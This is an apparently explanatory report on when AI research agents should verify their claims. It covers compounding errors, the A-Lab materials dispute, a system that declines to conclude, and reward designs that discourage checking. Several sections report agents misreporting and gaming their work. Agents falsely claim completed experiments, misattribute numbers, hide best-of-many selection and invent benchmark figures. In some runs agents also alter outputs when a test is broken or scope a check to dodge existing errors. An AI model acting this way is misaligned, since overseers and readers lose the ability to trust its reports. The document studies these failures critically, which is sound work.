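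A count of successes can also overstate how much evidence an agent has when many of the successes are alike. In one nuclease trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good variants, more than the required 190, but many were near-copies of each other. They formed only 142 distinct families, and the campaign required 175. Success with another near-copy is little evidence of whether a very different variant would work.

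### Twenty steps at 97%

A conclusion may depend on many steps, each of which the agent probably got right. If each of twenty steps has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. To have a 95% chance of getting all twenty right, the agent would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

Under the original costs, the agent may skip testing any single step, because 97% is above the 95% cut-off. But the conclusion has only a 54% chance of being right, which is well within the range where testing is worthwhile. The agent can therefore justifiably skip all twenty small checks but still need to test the conclusion. That test can catch an error in any step, although it may not show which step was wrong.

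Errors are often not independent. The conclusion would be right 97% of the time if they always occurred together, but 40% of the time if no two ever did. An agent usually doesn't know where the actual rate falls between these limits.

One mistake can also affect many later decisions when a system reuses its earlier results. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it skips some experiments by using a database of the reactions it has observed between pairs of substances. If a new recipe produces the same intermediate substances as an earlier one, the software infers the remaining reactions and doesn't heat the mixture further. This can reduce the number of recipes to try by up to 80%.

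The inference is sensible if the database is right. But automated analysis of X-ray measurements identifies the intermediates, and if it misidentifies one, the error carries over to every recipe that seems to pass through that substance. Szymanski and colleagues consider the analysis generally reliable for a sample's main component but less reliable for mixtures.

### Tests that never happen

An agent that skips tests when it is confident gets no feedback on those predictions. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions, 600 at 97% confidence and 400 at 70%. It tests only the 400, and 280 (70%) prove right, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. If only 80% of the other 600 are right, 120 errors have gone unnoticed, and another 1,000 predictions made in the same way would not reveal the problem. Some errors may surface when later work fails, but by then they can be hard to trace. The agent has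 to test some of its confident predictions as well, for example a random sample.

The same problem affects good candidates that an agent underrates and therefore never runs. Ko and colleagues tested their bonus for uncertain programs. When only the bonus in the improvement stage differed, the agent beat 45.4% of leaderboard entries with it and 38.6% without it. In the full searches without the gate, using the bonus beat picking the best predicted score by only about two points.

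The oxygen-evolution campaign shows a drawback of testing only promising candidates. The agent can measure oxides of two or three metals, but its program must rank oxides of four. Wen and Liu compared a strategy that always measured the most promising oxides with one that spread its measurements evenly. A model fitted to the promising oxides scored 0.407 on the four-metal oxides, and a model fitted to the even spread scored 0.497. The first model probably did worse because the promising oxides contained little information about what makes an oxide bad. However, the even spread found only about a third of the good catalysts required to pass, so an agent also needs to test promising candidates.

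In the coercivity campaign, there are two groups of strongly magnetic alloys, but published work points to only one. In 9 of 30 trials, the agent never reached one of the two groups. Measurements around a single group may all match the agent's predictions without revealing that it missed the other.

### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab became a test case for automated interpretation of experiments. In November 2023, its developers announced that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

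The laboratory identified its products using X-ray diffraction, which records the angles at which a powder scatters X-rays. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known materials. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half the connections in its final layers switched off at random, and used the share that agreed as its confidence score. A separate program then fitted a model of the sample to the pattern (Rietveld refinement). A synthesis counted as a full success if the target made up more than half of the product.

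Agreement among 100 versions of one network does not help detect mistakes they all share. If two materials have nearly identical patterns, every version can choose the wrong one.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 36 syntheses that the original paper classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found at least one error in the analysis of 35:

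- In 24 cases, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered material, and nothing in the data showed the order.
- In 18 cases, the fitted model matched the X-ray pattern very poorly.
- In 8 cases, the analysis used a different structure from the one that the paper claimed to have made.
- In 3 cases, the compound was already known.

In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, different atoms share positions at random. Real crystals are often disordered, but the Materials Project, the database of computed materials that supplied the targets, contains only ordered structures. The target list therefore had a built-in distribution shift. For example, five targets were ordered versions of lead and antimony oxides that chemists had described in disordered form in the 1980s.

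Leeman and colleagues also criticised how the laboratory tested its claims. A good fit to the target is weak evidence for a new material if a mixture of known materials fits equally well, so it hardly counts as a verification step unless researchers have looked for such mixtures. The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published images and did not claim their own fits were definitive.

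Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that a human could refine the X-ray data better.

A formal correction followed in January 2026, according to the Northwestern University magazine Helix (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the training set had mistakenly included its data. They then re-analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. These 36 are a different set from the 36 that the critics examined, because the correction also covers syntheses in which the target was less than half of the product. The corrected paper reports 36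 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful even if the material is a partly disordered version of the target, so the A-Lab may often have made roughly the intended material without making anything new. The correction concedes most of the critics' case on novelty. The re-analysis of reliability supports the laboratory's conclusion in 90% of the reported successes and leaves the other four unresolved. The laboratory's own developers did the re-analysis, although outside reviewers assessed it. Nobody could have worked out the 90% figure from the network's confidence scores alone.

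### A system that can refuse to conclude

In *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, Shah and Kartik (2026) argue that AI scientists lack a reliable way to report that none of their hypotheses fits the data. Their system, CARTOGRAPH, chooses experiments, decides when the results have settled a question, and gives no answer when every available model fits badly.

CARTOGRAPH starts with a library of rival models that disagree about certain quantities. One library contains three models of how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. For each possible experiment, the software calculates how strongly each disputed quantity would affect the differences between the models' predictions. It also works out which quantities, or combinations of them, earlier experiments have left undetermined. It then chooses the experiment that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty:

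expected reduction = tr(Λ) − tr((Λ⁻¹ + *G*)⁻¹).

Here Λ describes the current uncertainty about the undetermined quantities, *G* is the information the experiment would add, and tr adds up the variances. For a single quantity with variance *v*, an experiment with information *g* reduces the variance to 1/(1/*v* + *g*).

Suppose the absorption rate has a variance of 4 and the clearance rate a variance of 0.5. An absorption experiment with information 1 would reduce the variance from 4 to 0.8, a gain of 3.2. A clearance experiment with information 3 would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.2, a gain of only 0.3, because the clearance rate is already fairly certain. CARTOGRAPH therefore chooses the absorption experiment, even though its information value is lower. It treats the question as resolved once no quantities remain undetermined.

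Shah and Kartik tested these choices on a simulated chain of reactions, with 144 trials per system size. With eight mechanisms, CARTOGRAPH chose the best next experiment in 65% of trials, compared with 2% for a rule that picked the experiment on which the models disagreed most. With sixteen mechanisms, the figures were 72% and 7%. With two mechanisms, the methods tied in every trial, and with four, neither did well. Expected information gain, an established criterion, did almost as well as CARTOGRAPH on the larger systems, at 63% and 70%, so the advantage over the disagreement rule isn't unique to CARTOGRAPH.

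The formula makes a linear-Gaussian assumption, which means that near the current best estimate, results change in proportion to the unknown quantities and measurement errors follow a bell curve. This assumption fails if, for example, a drug's clearance levels off at the higher doses in the experiment, or if occasional measurements are wildly wrong. CARTOGRAPH may then choose a poor experiment or overestimate how much it has learned. Recalculating after each result helps with curved relationships but not with a badly wrong starting point.

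CARTOGRAPH decides differently when to refuse to name a model. After each experiment, it fits every model in the library to all the results so far and measures how badly the best one fits. If this misfit is above a limit, CARTOGRAPH reports that the library is inadequate. It names the best-fitting model only if the misfit is below the limit and that model is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

Shah and Kartik simulated three drugs whose behaviour none of the library's models could represent. One drug, for example, passed from the liver back into the gut and was absorbed again. Each time, CARTOGRAPH tentatively named a model at the start and withdrew it as later experiments increased the misfit. The final misfits were 0.26, 0.33 and 0.34, all above the limit of 0.25. For a fourth drug, which the library could represent, the misfit was 0.13 and CARTOGRAPH kept its answer. An agent that stopped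 testing after its first identification would have kept three wrong answers.

The result depends heavily on the choice of limit. At 0.30, CARTOGRAPH would have accepted one of the three wrong models, and at 0.35 all three. Four simulated drugs are also too few to show how often it would refuse wrongly. But the test does show why low uncertainty in a model's predictions is not enough. Measured uncertainty in the best-fitting model's predictions stayed low for all four drugs, including the three that no model could represent.

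Real data may fall outside a library much more often. Shah and Kartik tried to fit the same three models to 96 series of measurements from the US Environmental Protection Agency, each following a chemical in the body after an oral dose. They could fit all three models to only eight of the series.

They also applied a version of the refusal rule to the A-Lab's 40 reported successes. This version combined the misfit of the X-ray model with the amounts of target and other material in the sample. It flagged all four inconclusive compounds and 4 of the 36 confirmed ones. However, the measure of misfit came from the later manual analysis, so the test doesn't show that the laboratory could have caught the problems at the time. Misfit alone flagged none of the four inconclusive compounds, while a rule that flagged samples only for having too little target did exactly as well as the full rule.

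## Skipping a check and reporting that it was done

When an agent marks a claim as predicted and untested, each reader can decide whether the prediction is good enough for their purpose. A false report that the claim was tested removes that choice. With the original losses of 1 for a test and 20 for an error, an agent can reasonably skip testing a claim that is 97% likely to be right. But a reader who wants to build on the claim might lose 500 if it were wrong. If the agent discloses the skip, this reader runs the test and loses 1. If the agent falsely reports that the claim passed, the reader relies on it and loses 15 on average.

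False reports also make genuine tests less useful. Suppose an agent has 100 claims, each 80% likely to be right. It tests 75 of them, drops the 15 that fail, and reports the 60 that pass. It also reports the other 25 as tested, although five of them are wrong. Readers see 85 "tested" claims, of which 5.9% are wrong. With a loss of 20 per error, relying on one of these claims loses 1.18 on average, so readers who know the overall error rate should test all 85 themselves. If the agent had labelled the 25 untested claims, readers would have needed to test only those. The false reports also distort the agent's record, which now shows 85 successes in 100 predictions instead of 80.

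An integrity failure is a mismatch between what an agent reports and what the records show. It causes these losses whether the agent meant to mislead or was careless. A reviewer can usually establish the mismatch from the code and logs, but needs other evidence to determine why it happened.

### Fifteen open problems, 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for integrity failures in complete research papers written by agents. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a successful paper had to meet.

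Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that stated every grading condition, including that numbers in the agent's own paper must trace to the logs. There was no time limit, and when an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times so it could review and improve its work. The agents therefore had time to run the required checks and knew the rules for reporting them.

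GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then graded each paper four times against its code and logs. A paper had to pass every criterion to pass a gate, and it passed a criterion only if at least three of the four gradings agreed.

| Gate | What it requires | Papers that passed | Papers that met at least 90% of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Honest reporting that the records support | 21 | 31 |
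| Completeness | All the required files and records | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | Results that meet the scientist's standard | 0 | 12 |

None of the 135 papers passed all three gates. The strictness of the integrity gate doesn't explain most of the failures. Each paper faced about 18 integrity criteria on average and had to meet all of them, but lowering the requirement to 90% would admit only ten more papers, all from the three agents that already had some passes.

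The next table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had each of the three most common integrity failures. A paper can have more than one.

| Agent | False claims of completed work | Numbers that contradict the records | Paper does not match the code | Passed integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
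| Claude Fable 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 68 | 85 | 90 | 21 |

Half of the papers claimed work that the agent had not done. With only 15 papers per agent, a difference between one such paper and four could be chance. But the top three agents had 7 such papers out of 45 and the other six had 61 out of 90, which is much too large a gap to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 had far fewer than Claude Opus 5, which ran in the same software, so the problem isn't a fixed feature of one company's models.

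Some of the differences between companies may come from the software around the models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-examined these papers, note that a completeness check failed to run much more often for some Claude-based agents than for others.

Papers that failed the integrity gate also took longer to produce, with a median of 9.2 hours against 2.3 for those that passed. This seems to be because the slower agents tended to be less reliable, not because long runs cause failures. The association disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem.

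### How an agent comes to claim work it did not do

Some of the false claims are much more serious than others. In the judge's explanations, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found an agent that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when it had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never used. Running nine seeds instead of ten hardly changes how much a reader should trust the average, but if a simulation leaves out part of the model, its results may not apply to the model in the paper. The count of 68 therefore includes some papers whose false claim would have changed few readers' decisions.

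Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to see what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

One case involving Claude Fable 5 shows how an agent can skip experiments and still report that all of them were done. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, using the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing from that list. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews.

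The completion check could not have detected the missing runs, so it did not verify that the agent had carried out its plan. The agent may well have believed that the work was complete. A reader who saw only the paper and the "41/41" would have had no reason to doubt that it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol handled a different failure more openly. Its new method for modelling metals missed the target for learning from limited data and did worse than the existing method on all three additional metals. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper that didn't meet the scientist's standard but reported both failures.

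### The judge was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which scored highest. Language models can recognise and favour their own writing, so this self-grading is a serious weakness in the design.

Lee and colleagues defend their choice of GPT-6 Astra as judge in two ways. First, they compared it with Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 papers that each model graded four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. As they acknowledge, a consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always favoured itself could give the same grades every time.

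Second, they asked the original scientists to review papers without knowing which agent had written them. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its research goal, and the automated grading agreed with all of them. It also agreed with the scientists on 83% of the major weaknesses that both had assessed. But the reviewed papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this comparison can't show whether GPT-6 Astra favoured its own work. The comparison is also mainly evidence about scientific quality, because a scientist reading a paper can't tell whether a run it describes took place.

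Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this more directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers under the same criteria. This table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed.

| Company behind the agent | Papers | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

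The second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, yet it also found the fewest failures in the OpenAI agents' papers. Favouritism by GPT-6 Astra is therefore unlikely to explain their whole lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra overall, most of all towards Anthropic's agents. This might reflect favouritism, but in a sample this small it might also be chance.

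Pass rates depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. They agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one. The figure of 21 passes in 135 comes from one judge, and another might have passed considerably more, though even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30.

Nobody has established which judge is more accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people check individual numbers in the papers, but not the judges' verdicts or the criteria on which the two judges disagreed.

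### Real numbers in the wrong place

Two people on that team checked 256 numbers from 18 papers against the agents' result files, judging whether a file gave that value for the quantity the paper described. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files.

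About 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way, after adjusting for how the team chose the sample. One paper reported the baseline's accuracy as that of the new method meant to beat it. Another reported the result of a single seed as an average over three seeds. One agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching value in its files was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

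In the two parts of the sample that the team used for testing, an estimated 23% and 31% of reported results lacked a proper source. If about four-fifths of those were misattributed, then roughly a fifth to a quarter of all the results in these papers were real numbers attributed to the wrong source.

The labels seem fairly reliable. When both people labelled the same 48 numbers, they agreed on 94%. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier cases, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards misattribution, so its true rate may be slightly higher. Both labellers belonged to the research team, though.

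These results cover only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so they do not show that agents rarely claim work they never did. The team left out whole numbers because most of them are counts, dates or labels. The sample would therefore have missed the claim to have run ten seeds instead of nine, as well as any sentence stating that a result held up in a control experiment. The 81% describes numerical results, while the count of 68 papers concerns claims about completed work.

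A misattributed number can also hide a skipped test. If an agent never runs its new method on one dataset and reports the baseline's score as the new method's, a search of its files for the value alone would find a match and miss the problem. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for the right source of a number in a paper without using a language model. It compares the words around the number with the words around the same value in the result files. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered values, and certifies the number only if the real value matches better than all ten. Of the 85 labelled results it certified, 78 had a proper source. The program fails to certify about two-thirds of well-sourced numbers.

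The program has no papers of its own to favour, so its results are a useful comparison with GPT-6 Astra's grading. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. This supports the grading, which rated the OpenAI agents' reporting as the most accurate, although the program had processed only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

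The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of Claude's numbers. One possible reason is that the judge's criteria covered only two or three groups of headline numbers per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified claims. Some had a source that the program had missed, and others were values that the agent had worked out while writing and never saved.

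### Careless or deliberate

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is poor record-keeping rather than fabrication, because papers often failed the checks that compared the text with the work but rarely failed those designed to catch obvious cheating. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code, 26% of those on whether the agent had done what it claimed, and only 1% of those for results typed directly into the code.

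This shows that agents rarely used one crude form of cheating, but it doesn't show that the other errors were innocent. An agent that wants to appear to have run a control can just write that it did, without planting a number in its code. The paper and files would look the same as if the agent had planned the control, forgotten to run it, and described the plan as completed work.

The direction of the errors would be better evidence of whether they were careless. Careless mistakes should sometimes favour the agent's own method and sometimes count against it, so if nearly all the misattributed numbers made the method look better, carelessness would be a poor explanation. The labels record only whether each number has the right source, not whether the error favoured the agent's method.

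An agent's written reasoning can show that it knew about a problem. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than that.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe agents that made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. The task didn't allow the selection, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

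A report of the best of many similar runs can mislead even if every number in it comes from a real run, because the best result is partly luck. The missing verification step is a fresh run of the winning setup. Mentioning in passing that the result was the best of many does little good if readers miss it or can't tell how many runs there were.

Transcripts like these show that the agent knew what it was doing, which result files can't show. They don't prove that it intended to deceive anyone, since it may have regarded the selection as normal practice. A transcript with no sign of awareness doesn't prove that a mistake was innocent either, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Whether a mistake was innocent matters to developers because better record-keeping could prevent many careless errors but would not stop an agent that training had rewarded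 for appearing successful.

### A main agent that double-checked its helpers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much more honest reporting in two detailed case studies. The researchers took questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

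Both reviewers rejected the papers, mainly because the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the evidence did not support the conclusions. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting experiments to make its conclusions more attractive. The agents started with ambitious claims but dropped them when the results were negative. They also supplied code to reproduce every result.

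Each main agent, or orchestrator, could delegate tasks to subagents, which worked separately and reported back. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. They had told the orchestrator to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases before the results reached the final paper.

Five cases are too few to show that this check is reliable. An orchestrator that caught only 55% of misreports would have a 5% chance of catching five out of five. The count also leaves out any misreport that both the orchestrator and the people who later read the logs missed.

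Claude Opus 4.8 was also among the models that did badly in the larger test, where 9 of its 15 papers contained false claims of completed work and none passed the integrity gate. The instruction to double-check may explain some of the difference, but so may chance. If 60% of its papers contain such a claim, there is a 16% chance that two papers would both be free of them. The standards also differed. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more attractive, so they might not have counted a paper that reported ten seeds when nine were run. The judge in the larger test checked each paper against a long list of specific criteria.

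The case studies also show that honest disclosure can fail to inform readers. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agents often added qualifications instead of running better experiments. One of the human reviewers, David Africa, called the result "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring" the work and its findings. Readers need to find out which claims the agent tested, and that is hard when the relevant warning is one of dozens.

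### Misreporting in everyday coding

Serious misreporting seems to be much less common in everyday programming. In SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent severely overstated its success in about 1.8% of sessions. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent then recorded specific decisions as the user's in a file for other agents to follow.

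The 1.8% is not directly comparable with the half of research papers that claimed work the agent had not done. It covers only severe cases, while the count for papers includes small discrepancies. A research paper also contains many claims about what the agent did, while a coding session may contain very few. A language model identified the cases from transcripts, and an agent's omissions are harder to notice than its false statements.

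Even a low rate of false reports can justify repeating a check when an error would be very harmful. Suppose 1.8% of reports are false, every false report conceals a wrong result, and repeating the test means a loss of 1. If an error means a loss of 20, relying on a report loses 0.36 on average, which is less than 1, so the reader need not repeat the test. If an error means a loss of 500, the average loss rises to 9, and the reader should repeat the test even though the agent reported a pass.

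## How training shapes the choice to check

An agent that reports tests it never ran may have learned to do so in training. Developers train most current language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. If skipping a check tends to bring a higher reward than running it, the model will tend to learn to skip it, even if its developers never intended that.

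### Two rewards that teach skipping

Suppose an agent has a claim that is 80% likely to be right, and a test would show whether it is. One grader reads only the final report. It gives 1 point for a claim reported as passing its test, 0.5 for one labeled untested, and 0 for one reported as failing. Another grader has the correct answer and gives 1 point for a right claim and 0 for anything else.

| What the agent does | Average reward from a grader that reads the report | Average reward from a grader that knows the truth |
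|---|---|---|
| Runs the test and reports the result | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Skips the test and labels the claim untested | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Skips the test and reports a pass | 1 | 0.8 |

Under the first grader, running the test can only lower the reward, because one time in five it reveals a failure. A false report earns the most, and an honest label earns the least. The second grader removes the advantage of lying but still gives the agent no reason to test, since a wrong claim earns the same as a dropped one. Any penalty for running the test then makes skipping it the better choice.

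Developers may be tempted to use such penalties because tool calls take time and money. Suppose a developer deducts 0.1 points for every call, useful or not, and gives 1 point for a correct result. If a check exposes an error, the agent can fix it and earn the point it would have lost. The table compares three checks, with losses and costs in the same units as the earlier examples.

| Check | Chance of exposing an error | Average loss prevented | Real cost | Change in reward from running it |
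|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count examples shared by training and test data | 4% | 20 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Repeat a training run | 15% | 0.3 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Reopen a settings file | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.09 |

The agent learns to skip the count, even though the count saves 2,000 times the resources it uses. It also skips the look at the settings, which is pointless, but keeps the training run, which uses more resources than it saves. If the developer doubles the penalty per call, the agent drops the training run too. The reward is wrong because it penalizes every call equally and treats every error as equally harmful.

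Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, saw a similar effect without any training, when they told models in a prompt that tools were expensive. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has easy tasks that models can mostly solve without tools and hard ones that they almost never can. On average across six models, the instruction to use tools sparingly removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on the easy tasks and 11.1 on the hard ones, so the loss per call removed was nearly three times as large on hard tasks. This shows that models discouraged from checking in general can also skip checks they need.

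### Work that only looks finished

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders mostly have to infer the rewards' effects from how models behave. In 2026, researchers studied "task gaming", in which a model only appears to complete a task, such as by declaring unfinished work done. They placed models in simulated jobs and changed one circumstance at a time.

In the most realistic job, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. It had a local benchmark that measured both speed and appearance. The system that automatically accepted finished work normally tested both too, but that test wasn't working, and the model could see this. Its instructions were to submit the work if it met the target and otherwise to undo the changes.

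In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by changing the charts' colours, noted that no test would catch this, and submitted the work. The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the test was working again, the cheating stopped. A notice that the test was still out of order made little difference. The model's choice therefore depended on whether a check would expose the failure, which is what training with the first grader in the table would teach.

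Another run looked more like an ordinary skipped test. The computer was overloaded, and the benchmark gave times between 164 and 811 milliseconds, which the model reasonably distrusted. It then used a figure of 129 milliseconds for one stage, guessed about 20 for the rest, and submitted the work based on the total of 149.

When rerun from a point before the decision, the model submitted the work in 73 of 96 attempts, and in 55 of 57 when it received a notice that the test was working again. Fear of exposure doesn't explain this behavior. The researchers describe it as the model deluding itself. A milder reading is that the model was leaving the test to the automatic system, which would be sensible if that system ran one, but the instructions allowed it to submit only work that had met the target.

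The model's report is harder to excuse than its estimate. In 38 of 100 continuations, the model described its work with benchmark results it had never obtained. When an automated reviewer asked whether the work met the time limit, the model invented benchmark figures in 109 of 691 replies. Its written reasoning usually contained no plan to deceive, only a statement that it would now write the description or answer the question.

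In another task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to write an automatic check that would block new code if any file in a project had type errors (mismatches between kinds of data), and then get its own change past the check. The project already had 258 such errors. The model left them unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, typically by writing a check that looked only at the files it had just changed. Telling it that a senior engineer would review the check reduced this behavior more than telling it that a simple text-matching program would.

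GPT-OSS-120B also took fewer shortcuts in this job when told that more of its work would be reviewed. Afterward, the researchers asked it whether the task was complete and correct. In 92% of cases, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it wasn't, but it said so in its answer in only 33% of cases.

In a small programming task, one of six tests wrongly required the program to classify 7 as not prime, and the model could read how the tests determined its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote code to satisfy the faulty test more than ten times as often when only a perfect result counted as when an honest program would earn five-sixths of the points. The task was contrived, since it offered no honest way to earn full marks. Letting the model ask the user a question cut the cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%. A research agent may likewise need some credit for an honest negative result, and a way to report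 that it can't run a test.

None of these experiments changed how a model was trained. The researchers suspect that training reinforced the misleading reports because graders scored them well, but other causes could produce the same behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to false reports of testing could help identify their cause.

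### Rewarding honest confidence

A remedy for overconfidence is to reward the model for stating accurate probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best average score by stating the probability it really believes. The Brier score, the squared difference between stated probability and outcome, has this property. If a claim is right with probability *p* and the agent states *q*, the average score is

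*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. Lower scores are better, so the agent does best by being honest.

Other plausible reward rules fail to encourage accurate confidence reports. Suppose an agent states confidence *q* in a claim, then gains *q* points if it is right and loses *q* points if it is wrong. If it thinks it has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is (2*p* − 1)*q*, so it should claim 100% confidence whenever *p* is above 50%. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores confidence, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that training on it can be expected to produce an overconfident model.

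Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combined the two aims in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

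| Training | Right, same task | AUROC | Calibration gap | Right, other tasks | AUROC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training only for right answers improved the model's accuracy, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its calibration gap was 0.37, the same as for a model that gives every answer 100% confidence and gets 63% right.

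Adding the Brier score nearly closed the calibration gap on the familiar task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ranking improved less. The model would have had a Brier score of about 0.24 if it had always stated 62% confidence, and it achieved 0.21, so it mostly learned how often it is right overall. On other tasks the calibration gap was still 0.21, far too large for a rule that skips tests above 95% confidence.

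Later work builds on this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it to models that reason about several possible answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. These methods need tasks with known answers. For a research agent, that means experiments someone has already run, such as those Igoe and colleagues used to train Ibis0.

### Being wrong on purpose

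The Brier score can't safely be the whole reward. A claim that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, gets a perfect score of 0. A claim with a 60% chance of being right, honestly stated with 60% confidence, scores 0.24 on average, which is worse. A research agent trained only on this score could learn to propose absurd hypotheses and correctly predict that they will fail.

The combined reward prevents this. When the stated confidence equals the probability *p* of being right, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*. The 60% claim earns 0.36 on average, and the absurd one earns nothing.

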